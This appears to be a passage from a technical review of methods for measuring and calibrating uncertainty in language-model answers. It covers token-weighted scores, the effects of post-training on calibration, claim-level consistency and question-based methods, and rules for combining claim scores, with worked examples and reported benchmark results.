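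The gains were largest in translation and mostly absent in news summarisation, even though a summary can be acceptably written in more ways than a translation. On both news datasets, several methods that compare outputs produced with parts of the network randomly switched off had correlations of roughly 0.25 to 0.38, well above those for tail thinness. Flores and colleagues suggest that 100 outputs may be too few for such open-ended tasks. The grading may also have contributed, because summaries score higher when they share more words with a reference summary.

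More basically, both scores depend only on how the probability is spread. Four good names for a river and four conflicting guesses at one person's birth year can have the same spread, and so the same scores. The scores can therefore show that a model prefers a small set of answers, but not whether all of those answers are acceptable. Tail thinness also performed much like ordinary entropy over the outputs.

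### Words that carry little of the meaning

Most of the tokens in an answer are articles, prepositions and other words that could change without affecting the facts. An average over all tokens gives each of these words as much weight as a name or a date. Duan and colleagues studied short answers by the model OPT-13B, deleting one token at a time and using a separate model to measure how much the meaning changed. Most tokens mattered little, but together they accounted for most of the total uncertainty. In their example "density of an object", much of the uncertainty falls on "of".

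Their method, Shifting Attention to Relevance (SAR), uses the deletion test to weight the tokens. If g is the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the answer with and without token t, the token's relevance is 1 − g. Dividing each relevance by the total for the answer gives weights rₜ that sum to 1, and the token-level score is

uncertainty = −Σₜ rₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Suppose the four words of "density of an object" have weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.15. The model gives a low probability to "of" in the first row below and to "density" in the second.

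| Probabilities of the four words | Plain average uncertainty | Weighted uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| 0.2, 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.51 | 1.16 |

The plain average is the same in both cases, but the weighted score is more than four times as high when the doubt is about the key word.

The gain from token weights was modest. Across four chat models and two sets of questions, the token-level score had an average AUROC of 0.678, compared with 0.644 for the length-normalised score and 0.675 for the plain sum. A sentence-level version, which lowers the uncertainty of a sampled answer when other samples resemble it, reached 0.727 without token weights and 0.724 with them. The combination did help OPT-30B, one of the models without chat training. On questions about a passage, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.748, compared with 0.723 for either part alone.

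MARS, or Meaning-Aware Response Scoring, is a similar method from Bakman, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *MARS*. It replaces the geometric mean of the token probabilities with a weighted version:

score = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)^wₜ, where wₜ = 1/(2T) + uₜ/2

Half of the total weight is thus spread evenly over the T tokens, and the other half is divided in proportion to their importance scores uₜ, which sum to 1. To find these scores, the method hides one phrase at a time and uses a model trained to grade answers to check whether the shortened answer still matches the original, given the question. In "Mars is known as the Red Planet", an answer to a question about which planet has that name, hiding "Mars" reduces the match most. A small network is trained to reproduce these judgements so that the method needs only one extra pass per answer.

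On three sets of factual questions and five models, MARS raised the AUROC of the average-probability score by an average of 2.8 points and the AUROC of semantic entropy by at most 1.5 points. On 415 medical questions, whose answers often ran to several sentences, it raised the AUROC of the average-probability score only from 62.4% to 62.9%.

Both methods assume that a few words hold the answer and that deleting a word reveals its importance. This is reasonable for a question about one planet, but a report may contain a hundred facts, and deleting any one of them barely changes the overall meaning. MARS also greatly magnifies small differences when it converts the grader's judgements into weights. If hiding one phrase lowers the grade by 0.05 more than hiding another, the first gets about 150 times the weight. In a long answer, much of the weight could therefore go to one or two phrases more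 or less by accident.

Huang, Datla and colleagues (2025) raise a similar objection in *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence*. They built a filter for answers given to customer-support staff at the bank Capital One, and argue that token-based scores don't scale to answers of several sentences, where no small set of tokens determines whether the answer is correct.

Weighting individual tokens causes problems too, because models often split rare medical terms into several tokens, and SAR may then give parts of the same word different relevance. *Word-Sequence Entropy* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2024) gives every token in a word the relevance of the whole word. It also changes the similarity measure, so its gain of five AUROC points over SAR on one medical dataset can't be attributed to whole-word weighting alone.

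Even with perfect weights, a key word can have a low probability because a synonym was equally likely. Claim-conditioned probability, a method for scoring separate claims, tries to solve this wording problem.

### What the model has already written

An early mistake can raise the probabilities of the tokens that follow, as in the drug-trial summary that gives the wrong starting year, 2019, and then mentions "its second year, 2020". Suppose the model gave 2019 a probability of 30% and the correct year, 2018, a probability of 70%. Given a 2019 start, the token "2020" might have a probability of 0.97; given a 2018 start, 0.02. Before the model committed itself to a starting year, its probability that the second year was 2020 was

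0.3 × 0.97 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.31

The token's probability, 0.97, measures how well the year fits the previous sentence. A long answer that refers back to a mistake more often contains more of these highly probable tokens, which raises its average token probability.

The same thing happens on a small scale within words and names. Asked who wrote *Hamlet*, a model may produce "Shakespeare" as two tokens, "Shake" and "-speare". Once it has written the first, the second is almost certain, so the second token's probability is no evidence that Shakespeare is the right answer. Bakman and colleagues tested how much this matters for MARS by giving each phrase's importance weight to a single token. With Llama 2 7B on trivia questions, the AUROC was 75.1% when the weight went to the least probable token in the phrase and 69.9% when it went to the most probable one. Without MARS, it was 70.2%. This supports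 the general point for tokens within a phrase, but it doesn't measure how much a wrong premise inflates the probabilities of whole sentences later.

A model's confidence in an answer also depends on whether the answer is presented as its own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six chat models exam questions with a proposed answer, formatted either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. They then asked whether the answer was correct and measured the probability of the token for "true". This probability was on average 15.8 percentage points higher when the same answer appeared as the model's own. They tested every answer option, including the wrong ones, so better answers cannot explain the difference. Moving the answer into the user's message lowered the expected calibration error (ECE)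 by an average of 0.098, without retraining.

### What post-training does to the probabilities

A base model has learned only to predict the next token of existing text. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which usually combines supervised fine-tuning on example conversations with reinforcement learning or training on human preferences. Post-training changes the token probabilities even where the model's knowledge stays much the same.

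Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. After post-training, average accuracy rose from 68% to 73%, but average ECE also rose, from 0.06 to 0.22. Most of the increase in ECE appeared without the chat template, the formatting that marks who is speaking; adding the template raised ECE by less than 0.03. The increase in ECE ranged from about 0.05 for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.36 for Gemma 3 4B.

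These answers are single letters, but *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) studied open questions. It sampled 50 responses to each question, reduced each response to a short answer, and defined confidence as the share of responses that gave the most common answer. In over 650 experiments with models of up to 72 billion parameters, base models were nearly always well calibrated in this sense when they replied in a word or a sentence, and small models were about as well calibrated as large ones. Many post-trained models were overconfident.

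Their explanation starts from the loss that base models minimise, which is −log p for each token of the training text. If a model is right only 60% of the time when it puts 70% of its probability on one meaning, it could lower its loss by shifting some probability away from every wording of that meaning, so training should remove the mismatch. This works only if the model can predict, before it starts to write, how likely it is to give each answer. Training on rewards or preferences has a different objective, so it doesn't guarantee calibration.

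Two of their results fit this account. First, the base model and a supervised fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B were both better calibrated than a version also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Second, base models became poorly calibrated on maths when they wrote out their reasoning first, presumably because they couldn't predict the answer in advance. They were underconfident. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but it made up well below 100% of the 50 samples. A base model's good calibration may therefore not hold for long answers, which also take several steps to write.

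Studies agree less about the effect of supervised fine-tuning. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) shows that instruction-tuned models become overconfident on MMLU regardless of the tuning dataset. Using label smoothing during fine-tuning, which trains the model to give the correct token slightly less than 100% probability, reduced the calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. The findings may conflict because this paper measured the probabilities of answer letters while Nakkiran and colleagues measured sampled meanings, or because Nakkiran and colleagues' direct comparison covers only one family of models.

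Evaluation also encourages confident guessing. As *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out, most benchmarks give zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so developers who optimise for these benchmarks reward such guesses.

### What the probabilities still reveal

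The MARS experiments tested both the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, which gives some indication of how post-training affects ranking. Averaged over the three question sets, length-normalised probability had an AUROC of 67.8% for the base model and 66.8% for the chat model, so post-training barely changed how well it ranked answers. The AUROC of semantic entropy fell more, from 74.3% to 70.7%, but was still higher. The two versions don't get the same questions right, so the comparison is rough.

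A good AUROC may reflect something as simple as the difficulty of the question. Pishehvar and colleagues tested whether a small model's uncertainty can show when to pass a question to a larger one. On invented arithmetic problems, semantic entropy looked promising, but multiplying the number of digits by the number of operations, which requires no language model, worked just as well. The average token log-probability did worse than chance in four measurements. On grade-school word problems, however, semantic entropy separated the small model's right and wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.871, far better than a measure of difficulty based on the number of steps in the reference solution.

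Token probabilities are most informative about errors that vary from sample to sample. A model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may name the correct mutation, KRAS G12C, in one sample and the incorrect G12D in the next. Resampling exposes such arbitrary errors, which Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, but not a misconception that the model learned from its training data and repeats every time. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a small Qwen model whose sampled answers to a maths question agreed on a wrong result. The model's internal activations still lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty, so in this case they held some evidence of doubt that was missing from the meanings of its answers.

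## How can uncertainty about correctness be measured claim by claim?

Claim-level methods work in three steps. They divide an answer into sentences or claims, give each one a confidence score, and use the scores to flag, remove or rewrite the doubtful parts. An invented sentence from a biography can illustrate each step:

*Maria Keller was born in Vienna and worked as a doctor.*

Suppose Keller was indeed born in Vienna but worked as a lawyer. The sentence then contains a true claim and a false one, and a good method should distinguish them.

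### Extracting the claims

Simple software can split a text into sentences. To extract claims, Bouchard and colleagues prompted a language model to write each fact as a statement that makes sense on its own, using names instead of pronouns. The example becomes "Maria Keller was born in Vienna" and "Maria Keller worked as a doctor". In their experiments, a typical response had about five sentences and 25 claims.

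The model that extracts claims can distort a claim, miss one, or write one that is unclear without the surrounding text. Two of the researchers checked 410 claims from 15 responses by hand. One claim misstated the response, 13 were unclear without the surrounding text, and three claims were missing. The check was small and not independent, but it suggests that extraction adds few errors in short factual texts.

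The size of the claims is harder to control. One worked example in the extraction prompt splits a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins into eight claims. Three of them overlap: he was the command module pilot, he was the command module pilot for Apollo 11, and he was the command module pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969. If he had never been the pilot, one mistake would count three times. Claims can also be too large. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) mentions an extracted claim that gives both a birth year and a birthplace. Bakman and colleagues ran every extracted claim through a second round of extraction because many still contained more than one fact.

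### Checking a claim against other samples

A model that knows a fact will probably repeat it when asked the same question again, whereas a guess is likely to change. LUQ, a method from Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LUQ*, uses this idea to score sentences. It samples several answers to the prompt and has a natural language inference (NLI) model compare each sentence with each of the other answers. An NLI model is a classifier that estimates whether one text entails another, contradicts it or is neutral. For a sentence s and a sampled answer r, the LUQ score is

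P(entail | s, r) = pₑ / (pₑ + p_c)

where pₑ and p_c are the probabilities of entailment and contradiction. The sentence's confidence score is the average over all the samples.

LUQ has two variants. LUQ-Atomic scores claims instead of sentences. LUQ-Pair compares a sentence with each sentence of the other answer and keeps the best match, because NLI models can perform poorly on long texts.

Suppose the model writes five more biographies of Keller.

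| Sample | Birthplace | Job |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vienna | doctor |
| 2 | Vienna | lawyer |
| 3 | Vienna | doctor |
| 4 | Vienna | lawyer |
| 5 | not mentioned | not mentioned |

Four of the five samples support the claim that she was born in Vienna, and two support the claim that she was a doctor. Only two support the whole sentence, so scoring by sentence would give the correct birthplace the same low score as the wrong job.

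Sample 5 addresses neither claim, which leaves open how to score it. Suppose that, for each claim, the NLI model gives this sample a 2% probability of entailment, 2% of contradiction and 96% of being neutral, and that it gives one label 100% for every other sample. Three common formulas then give quite different results.

| Formula | Score from the silent sample | "Born in Vienna" | "Worked as a doctor" |
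|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, pₑ | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| LUQ ratio, pₑ / (pₑ + p_c) | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Non-contradiction, 1 − p_c | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The choice of formula matters most for a claim that appears in none of the other samples, such as an invented prize. With five other samples, such a claim scores 0.02 with the first formula, 0.50 with the second and 0.98 with the third. Bouchard and colleagues compared all three formulas on claims, and plain entailment ranked the claims best for every model and dataset they tested.

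### Claim-conditioned probability

Sampling multiple answers takes a lot of compute. Claim-conditioned probability (CCP), which Fadeeva and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs only one answer and its token probabilities. It is designed to ignore uncertainty about which synonym to use.

For each meaningful word in a claim, CCP looks at the other words to which the model gave a high probability at that point. An NLI model sorts them into words that preserve the meaning, words that contradict it and words that do neither. The score for the written word w is

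CCP(w) = Σ p(v) over v in E / Σ p(v) over v in E or K

Here E contains w and the alternatives that entail it, and K contains the alternatives that contradict it. A claim's confidence score is the product of the CCP values of its meaningful words.

| Word written | Same meaning (E) | Contradictory (K) | Neither | CCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna | Vienna 0.80 | Graz 0.10 | Austria 0.10 | 0.80 / 0.90 = 0.89 |
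| doctor | doctor 0.30, physician 0.20 | lawyer 0.30 | volunteer 0.20 | 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.63 |

The raw probability of "doctor" is only 0.30, partly because "physician" would have worked just as well. To isolate the model's uncertainty about the fact itself, CCP adds the two probabilities together, so uncertainty about wording no longer counts against the claim. It also leaves out "Austria", since a model that is uncertain whether to name a city or a country may not be uncertain about either one.

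CCP still depends on the text the model has already written. If an earlier sentence says that Keller studied medicine, "doctor" will have a high CCP whether or not she did.

### Asking about each claim afresh

Another way to remove the influence of earlier text is to turn the claim into a question and put it to the model separately. Bakman and colleagues compared three ways of applying methods designed for short answers to claims:

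1. Use the original prompt ("Who is Maria Keller?") as the question and the claim as the answer.
2. Write a question that the claim would answer, such as "What was Maria Keller's job?", and score the claim as the answer to that.
3. Have the model answer the new question itself. If its answer agrees with the claim, score the new answer; if not, give the claim the highest possible uncertainty.

They tested these strategies with Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini on 50 prompts from each of two sets, one of biographies and one covering 38 topics. The third strategy generally did best and the first worst. Averaging over five questions per claim nearly always helped. But the methods ranked claims from long answers noticeably less well than they ranked answers to trivia questions.

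Bouchard and colleagues also tested question-based scores, which did much worse than entailment. This may be partly because they wrote one question per claim and measured only how well the new answers agreed with one another. If the model wrote "doctor" in the biography but answered "lawyer" every time, the "doctor" claim would get a high score. Bakman and colleagues' third strategy would catch this mismatch.

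Some claims are also hard to turn into good questions. Bouchard and colleagues give the example of Katherine Ryan, a comedian, writer, presenter, actress and singer. The claim that she was an actor leads to the question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", which has several correct answers, so the answers can vary whether or not the claim is true. The alternative, "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?", contains the answer.

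Interrogative uncertainty quantification (IUQ) combines questions about each claim with support from other samples. For each claim, the model writes up to three questions and answers each one several times without seeing the original response. It estimates how far the answers contradict the claim and the claims before it. The claim's faithfulness, F, is one minus the average contradiction. If the answers about Keller's job are "lawyer", "lawyer" and "doctor", with contradictions of 1, 1 and 0, F is 0.33.

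Since a false claim early in a biography can lead to more false claims later, IUQ carries doubt forward. The weight for claim i is

Wᵢ = Σ (1 − Fⱼ) · e^(−λ(i − j)), summed over claims j = 1 to i

The constant λ controls how quickly the effect of an earlier claim fades. Fan and colleagues define the final uncertainty as S × W, where S is the share of samples that support the claim. As written, this gives a claim with no support an uncertainty of zero. They treat support as a sign of confidence in the rest of the paper, so the formula probably needs 1 − S or something similar in place of S.

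Fan and colleagues tested six models on 50 biographies and 50 prompts from LongFact, a set covering many topics. The table shows average AUROCs for the five models whose token probabilities were available.

| Score | Biographies | LongFact |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the claim's tokens | 0.620 | 0.552 |
| CCP | 0.651 | 0.533 |
| Token entropy of the fresh answers | 0.722 | 0.601 |
| Share of samples that support the claim | 0.853 | 0.726 |
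| IUQ | 0.887 | 0.742 |

CCP did slightly better than perplexity on biographies and slightly worse on LongFact, and both did much worse than a simple count of supporting samples. Token entropy was more useful when Fan and colleagues measured it on short answers to specific questions, but it still did worse than the count.

IUQ improved modestly on the count, and little of the gain came from carrying doubt forward. In an ablation on biographies with four of the models, the average AUROC was 0.825 for the count, 0.849 for IUQ without carrying doubt forward, and 0.856 with it. In another test, Fan and colleagues compared the fresh answers with later claims instead of earlier ones. This kept about 40% of the gain on biographies, so only part of the gain comes from detecting claims that the model made up to fit what it had already written.

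### Confidence that the model states

The approach that requires the least computation is to ask the model how sure it is. Bouchard and colleagues gave it six options for each claim, from "No chance (0%)" to "Almost certain (100%)". The resulting scores ranked claims better than chance but much worse than entailment did.

Training can improve them considerably. LoVeC, from Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LOVEC*, teaches a model to add a number from 0 to 10 after each sentence as it writes. During training, a fact-checking model compares the sentence with reference texts and gives it a factuality grade f, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If c is the stated confidence on the same scale, the sentence contributes

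1 + [f · ln c + (1 − f) · ln(1 − c)] / R

to the reward, where R is a constant. The best choice is c = f. The Keller sentence is half right, so f might be 0.5. The part in square brackets is then −0.69 for a stated confidence of 0.5 and −1.20 for 0.9. The penalty grows very steeply for a model that is almost certain of a false sentence.

One version of LoVeC uses this reward in GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces the better ones. Another uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of outputs, one preferred and one rejected. Both outputs contain the same sentences, but the preferred one has the fact-checker's grades as confidence scores, while the rejected one has random wrong scores.

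The table gives results for Llama 3 8B on two datasets not used for training. Each model scored the same fixed texts. The calibration error is a version of ECE for graded correctness, and the rank correlation is Spearman's; both are shown as percentages.

| Method | Biographies, calibration error | Biographies, rank correlation | PopQA, calibration error | PopQA, rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
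| Stated confidence, untrained | 25.3 | 10.8 | 22.1 | 18.3 |
| LUQ | 29.5 | 63.8 | 23.2 | 62.5 |
| LoVeC, supervised fine-tuning only | 25.8 | 56.0 | 25.9 | 52.7 |
| LoVeC, GRPO | 4.2 | 64.7 | 6.2 | 62.8 |
| LoVeC, DPO | 7.3 | 65.6 | 1.7 | 63.1 |

LoVeC is far better calibrated than LUQ but ranks sentences only slightly better. LoVeC had an advantage in the calibration comparison because it learned from graded sentences, while LUQ used no labels. Fitting LUQ's scores to some labelled examples would probably close part of the gap. LoVeC's advantage in speed is clearer, since it was about 20 times as fast as LUQ because it needs no extra samples. The two methods seem to detect different errors, since combining them raised the rank correlation by about five points.

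One example suggests that supervised fine-tuning was not enough because it taught the model to produce plausible scores without teaching it that 9 is closer to 10 than 0 is. For a correct sentence about King's College, Cambridge, the model with only supervised fine-tuning ranked 10 first, but its next choices were 0, 1 and 4. The GRPO model ranked the possible scores in order, from 10 down to 0.

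CURE, from Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trains a model to reason about what it knows, list its claims with a confidence for each, and write the final answer from the claims above a chosen threshold. The training has three stages. The first teaches the format. The second uses DPO on pairs with the same claims but different confidence, so that the model learns to match its confidence to the facts. The third uses GRPO to make the claims themselves more accurate, with a reward of

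Σ (z − 0.6), summed over all claims

where z is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for an incorrect one. A correct claim earns 0.4 and an incorrect one loses 0.6, so including a claim pays off only if its chance of being right is above 60%. This stage doesn't update the tokens that express confidence. When Liu and Wang rewarded accuracy and calibration together, the model tended to become highly confident about everything.

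On FactBench, a set of open-ended factual prompts, CURE raised AUROC from 0.541 for the base model to 0.667 and lowered ECE from 0.162 to 0.136. On biographies, it raised the share of correct claims from 46% to 66%, but the confidence scores got slightly worse, with ECE rising from 0.124 to 0.189 and AUROC falling from 0.691 to 0.676. The paper's headline gain of 39.9% on biographies is a relative improvement over a rival method, which got 47% of claims correct. The absolute difference is about 19 percentage points.

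### A direct comparison

Methods are hard to compare across these studies because the studies use different models, prompts and graders. Bouchard and colleagues ran many of the methods on the same answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick each wrote 500 biographies and answered 400 prompts asking for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves or mountains. Each model also wrote ten more answers to every prompt for the scores based on agreement between answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash extracted the claims and graded them against Wikipedia.

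The table averages the results over the five models. "Science" stands for the second set of prompts, which includes mountains.

| Score | AUROC, biographies | AUROC, science | ECE, biographies | ECE, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim entailment | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Claim, LUQ ratio (LUQ-Atomic) | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Claim non-contradiction | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Closeness centrality | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
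| PageRank | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Fresh answers, non-contradiction | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Stated confidence | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Sentence entailment | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

Closeness centrality and PageRank are scores computed from a graph that links each distinct claim from all the samples to the samples that entail it. A claim has high closeness centrality if it is only a few links away from everything else in the graph. Claim entailment is almost the same as counting a claim's direct links, and the rest of the graph adds very little. In each of the ten combinations of model and dataset, claim entailment had the best AUROC or was within 0.01 of it.

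None of the scores was well calibrated without adjustment. Even claim entailment was off by 12 to 16 percentage points on average. The calibration of stated confidence varied widely between models. On the science prompts, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.06 for Llama 4 and 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Scoring claims gave a higher AUROC than scoring sentences, but the difference partly reflects how sentences are graded. One false claim makes the whole sentence count as false, and graders agree less often about sentences than about claims. The stronger reason to score claims is that a false one can be removed without losing the rest of the sentence. In the Keller example, only claim-level scores make it possible to keep the claim about Vienna and remove the claim about the job.

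Matching individual sentences, as LUQ-Pair does, didn't help much here. The best score of this type averaged 0.65 on biographies, below the 0.69 for comparing a sentence with whole samples, and the two were about equal on science. Zhang and colleagues had found that LUQ-Pair beat LUQ, but they tested how well scores for whole answers tracked factuality.

### Using the scores

With a threshold of 0.5, claim entailment keeps Keller's birthplace (0.80) and rejects her job (0.40). An interface could highlight "worked as a doctor", or the system could remove the claim and have a language model rewrite the text as "Maria Keller was born in Vienna." The second option, called uncertainty-aware decoding, can remove a wrong job but can't supply the right one.

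Bouchard and colleagues found that filtering raised accuracy for all five models on both sets of prompts, and that claim entailment generally produced the largest gains. For Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, dropping half the claims raised accuracy from 72% to about 90%. A typical biography has 22 claims, about 16 correct and six wrong. The filter removes about five of the wrong claims, but also six correct ones. These figures appear to cover the retained claims and not the rewritten text, so they would not include any errors that the rewriting adds.

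Rewriting also gives the reader a shorter, more confident text with no sign that the original contained anything questionable, and the remaining errors may look more credible. To reduce this risk, the software released by Bouchard and colleagues reports the original response and the score of every claim, including the removed ones.

Bouchard and colleagues offer weak evidence for their conclusion that a filtering threshold tuned on one type of question works almost as well on another. They used the F1 score, which balances the share of kept claims that are right against the share of right claims that the filter keeps. On Llama 4's biographies, claim entailment had an F1 of 0.840 with a threshold tuned on other biographies and 0.812 with one tuned on the science prompts. But 69% of the claims were right before filtering, so keeping every claim would give an F1 of about 0.81, and the transferred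 threshold was no better than having no filter. On the science prompts, even a threshold tuned on the same type of question did no better than keeping every claim.

### When samples agree on a falsehood

Consistency-based scores rely on samples tending to agree on true claims and disagree on false ones, which they often do. Zhang and colleagues found that LUQ gave lower confidence scores to models' biographies of people who appear less often on Wikipedia, and these biographies were also less accurate. But samples can also agree on a false claim, because a model can make the same mistake repeatedly.

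Fan and colleagues give the example of Rory Byrne, an engineer and car designer. Llama 3.3 70B wrote five biographies of him, and three described him as an Irish architect. In one of those three, the model also invented a firm, a landmark tower and two awards, and all 11 claims were wrong. The claim that he was an Irish architect had a support score of 0.60, so a threshold of 0.5 would have kept it.

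Asking the model new questions revealed some of its uncertainty. When asked separately for Byrne's profession, it answered "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice, which gave the claim a faithfulness of only 0.17. But if it had answered "architect" every time, IUQ would have found nothing wrong. The questions were less useful for one of the invented awards. The model named different awards in its new answers but rated them as barely contradicting the biography, so the claim's faithfulness was 0.72. The warning sign was instead that none of the other samples mentioned the award.

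The filtering results suggest that such shared errors are fairly common. After the lower-scoring half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographical claims was removed, about a tenth of the rest were still wrong, even though other samples supported these errors at least as much as they supported a typical claim.

Shared errors may also make up a larger proportion of all errors as models improve. On biographies, three studies found that agreement was least informative for the strongest OpenAI model tested, which was also the most accurate model in the two studies that reported accuracy. The correlation between LUQ uncertainty and factuality was −0.60 for GPT-4 and between −0.71 and −0.85 for the other five models. Bouchard and colleagues and Fan and colleagues both found the lowest AUROC for GPT-4o. One possible explanation is that stronger models make fewer random errors, so a higher proportion of their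 remaining errors are ones they repeat. But GPT-4 also declined to answer 13% of the questions in the LUQ study, probably including many on which its samples would have disagreed. The pattern didn't hold on the science prompts, where GPT-4o had the second-highest AUROC of the five models.

Agreement can also be too low for a correct claim. If only one biography in five mentions that Keller played the cello, the claim will have little support, even if the model has learned this fact but tends to leave it out. A fresh question, such as "Which instrument did Maria Keller play?", can distinguish a fact that the model rarely mentions from one it hasn't learned.

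### The cost of checking every claim

With ten samples and 25 claims, claim entailment requires 250 comparisons per prompt. Bouchard and colleagues used a small NLI model for these comparisons, which took about 2.5 hours for a full dataset on one modest graphics processor, not counting the time to generate the answers. The graph-based scores took about 7.5 hours and sentence entailment about half an hour. Asking fresh questions about the claims requires fewer long samples but many more calls to the language model. Generating one question and six answers for each of 25 claims takes 175 calls per prompt.

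Fewer samples would often be enough. Increasing the number of samples from one to three raised the AUROC of the claim-response scores by about 0.05 to 0.07, while going beyond five typically added less than 0.01.

Measuring uncertainty claim by claim takes much more computation if a large language model does the comparisons. In the IUQ experiments, checking claims against the samples took about 136,000 tokens per prompt, compared with 1,300 for writing the samples. Fan and colleagues report that IUQ uses about 47% more tokens than a graph-based method. That figure includes the tokens used to grade the claims against Wikipedia, which a deployed system wouldn't do. Without grading, IUQ uses about 81% more.

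Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *AGSC*, save time by extracting claims from only some sentences. Their method first uses an NLI model to compare each whole sentence with the other samples. If the model mostly finds entailment or contradiction, the sentence stays whole. If the result is mostly neutral, the method splits the sentence into claims when the probabilities of entailment and contradiction differ by more than 0.1, and otherwise skips it as irrelevant. This took about 60% less time than splitting every sentence, and the resulting scores for whole answers tracked factuality better than LUQ's in most tests.

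The skipping rule can miss individual errors. If one biography says that Keller won a prize and none of the other samples mention it, both probabilities will be close to zero. The method will then skip the sentence, even though a detail that appears in only one sample may well be invented.

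## What does a single score for a whole answer stand for?

Suppose a claim-level method gives the five claims in a short answer well-calibrated confidence scores of 0.95, 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4. Three simple ways of combining these scores produce very different scores for the whole answer.

| Rule | Result | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.82 | The share of claims that are right |
| Product | 0.29 | The chance that every claim is right, if errors are independent |
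| Minimum | 0.40 | The chance that the weakest claim is right |

If a report has forty claims, each scored at 0.95, the mean and minimum are 0.95 but the product is 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13. The product therefore penalizes answers for having more claims, just as summed token log-probabilities penalize length. It also depends on how finely the extraction model splits the text. If the model turns one claim at 0.9 into three overlapping claims at 0.9 each, their contribution to the product falls from 0.9 to 0.73, although the answer hasn't changed.

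The report has the higher mean (0.95 against 0.82), but the short answer has the higher product (0.29 against 0.13). A lawyer who needs every claim in a court filing to be right should prefer the short answer. The report is better for a manager who wants a briefing that is mostly right. An editor deciding how much time to set aside for corrections needs the expected number of errors, which is 0.9 for the short answer and 2 for the report. Which text deserves more confidence therefore depends on how it will be used.

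### How correlated errors change the product

The mean is the expected share of correct claims whether or not errors tend to occur together, but the chance that every claim is right depends heavily on whether they do. In every row below, each of the report's forty claims has a 95% chance of being right.

| How errors occur | Chance that all forty claims are right |
|---|---|
| Every report has exactly two errors | 0 |
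| Errors are independent | 0.13 |
| 4% of reports are wrong throughout, and the few other errors are independent | 0.63 |
| 5% of reports are wrong throughout, and the rest have no errors | 0.95 |

A report can be wrong throughout if, for example, the model confuses two people with the same name.

King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, give the limits that apply when nobody knows how the errors are related. For n claims with confidences c₁ to cₙ,

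max(0, Σcᵢ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all right) ≤ min cᵢ

The chance that the whole answer is right is between 0.10 and 0.40 for the five-claim answer, and anywhere from 0 to 0.95 for the report. The lowest probability among the claims is therefore also the highest possible chance that the whole answer is right.

There is good evidence that errors in long outputs are related. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) tested more than 50 models on tasks with exactly one correct long output, such as multiplying matrices. When 15% of the earlier items in an output were wrong, later items were right only about half the time. Some problems are harder than others, which could produce the same pattern. To rule this out, Amit and colleagues edited the earlier items in a task that asks for the complement of a DNA sequence, then had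 the models rewrite the next item. Introducing errors made the next item less likely to be right, and correcting errors made it more likely to be right, but the effect of corrections was smaller. These are mechanical tasks, so the size of the effect may be quite different in a biography.

When errors cluster like this, multiplying each claim's overall chance of being right underestimates the chance that all the claims are right. The product would be exact, however the errors are related, if each confidence were the chance that a claim is right given that all the earlier claims are right. Methods that score each claim separately don't estimate that chance.

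Independence can still be a fair approximation. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) tested whether models followed ten rules linking their answers to questions about the risk of bias in a clinical trial. Raising each model's average success rate to the tenth power predicted that Llama 3.3 70B would follow all ten rules in 2.2% of trials, Qwen3 32B in 11.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 89.4%. The actual figures were slightly lower, at 0%, 8.8% and 89.0%, whereas clustered errors would have pushed them above the predictions. Some rules may have been harder than others, which would lower the actual figures because a product of unequal rates is smaller than a product of equal rates with the same average.

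### Matching the rule to the use

Bouchard and colleagues compared ways of combining claim scores into a single score for an answer, judging each by how well it tracked the share of correct claims. The mean did best overall, and using the minimum instead lowered the correlation by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. This is unsurprising, because the share of correct claims is itself an average. They add that the minimum may suit high-risk uses, where missing one unsupported claim is worse than misjudging the overall quality.

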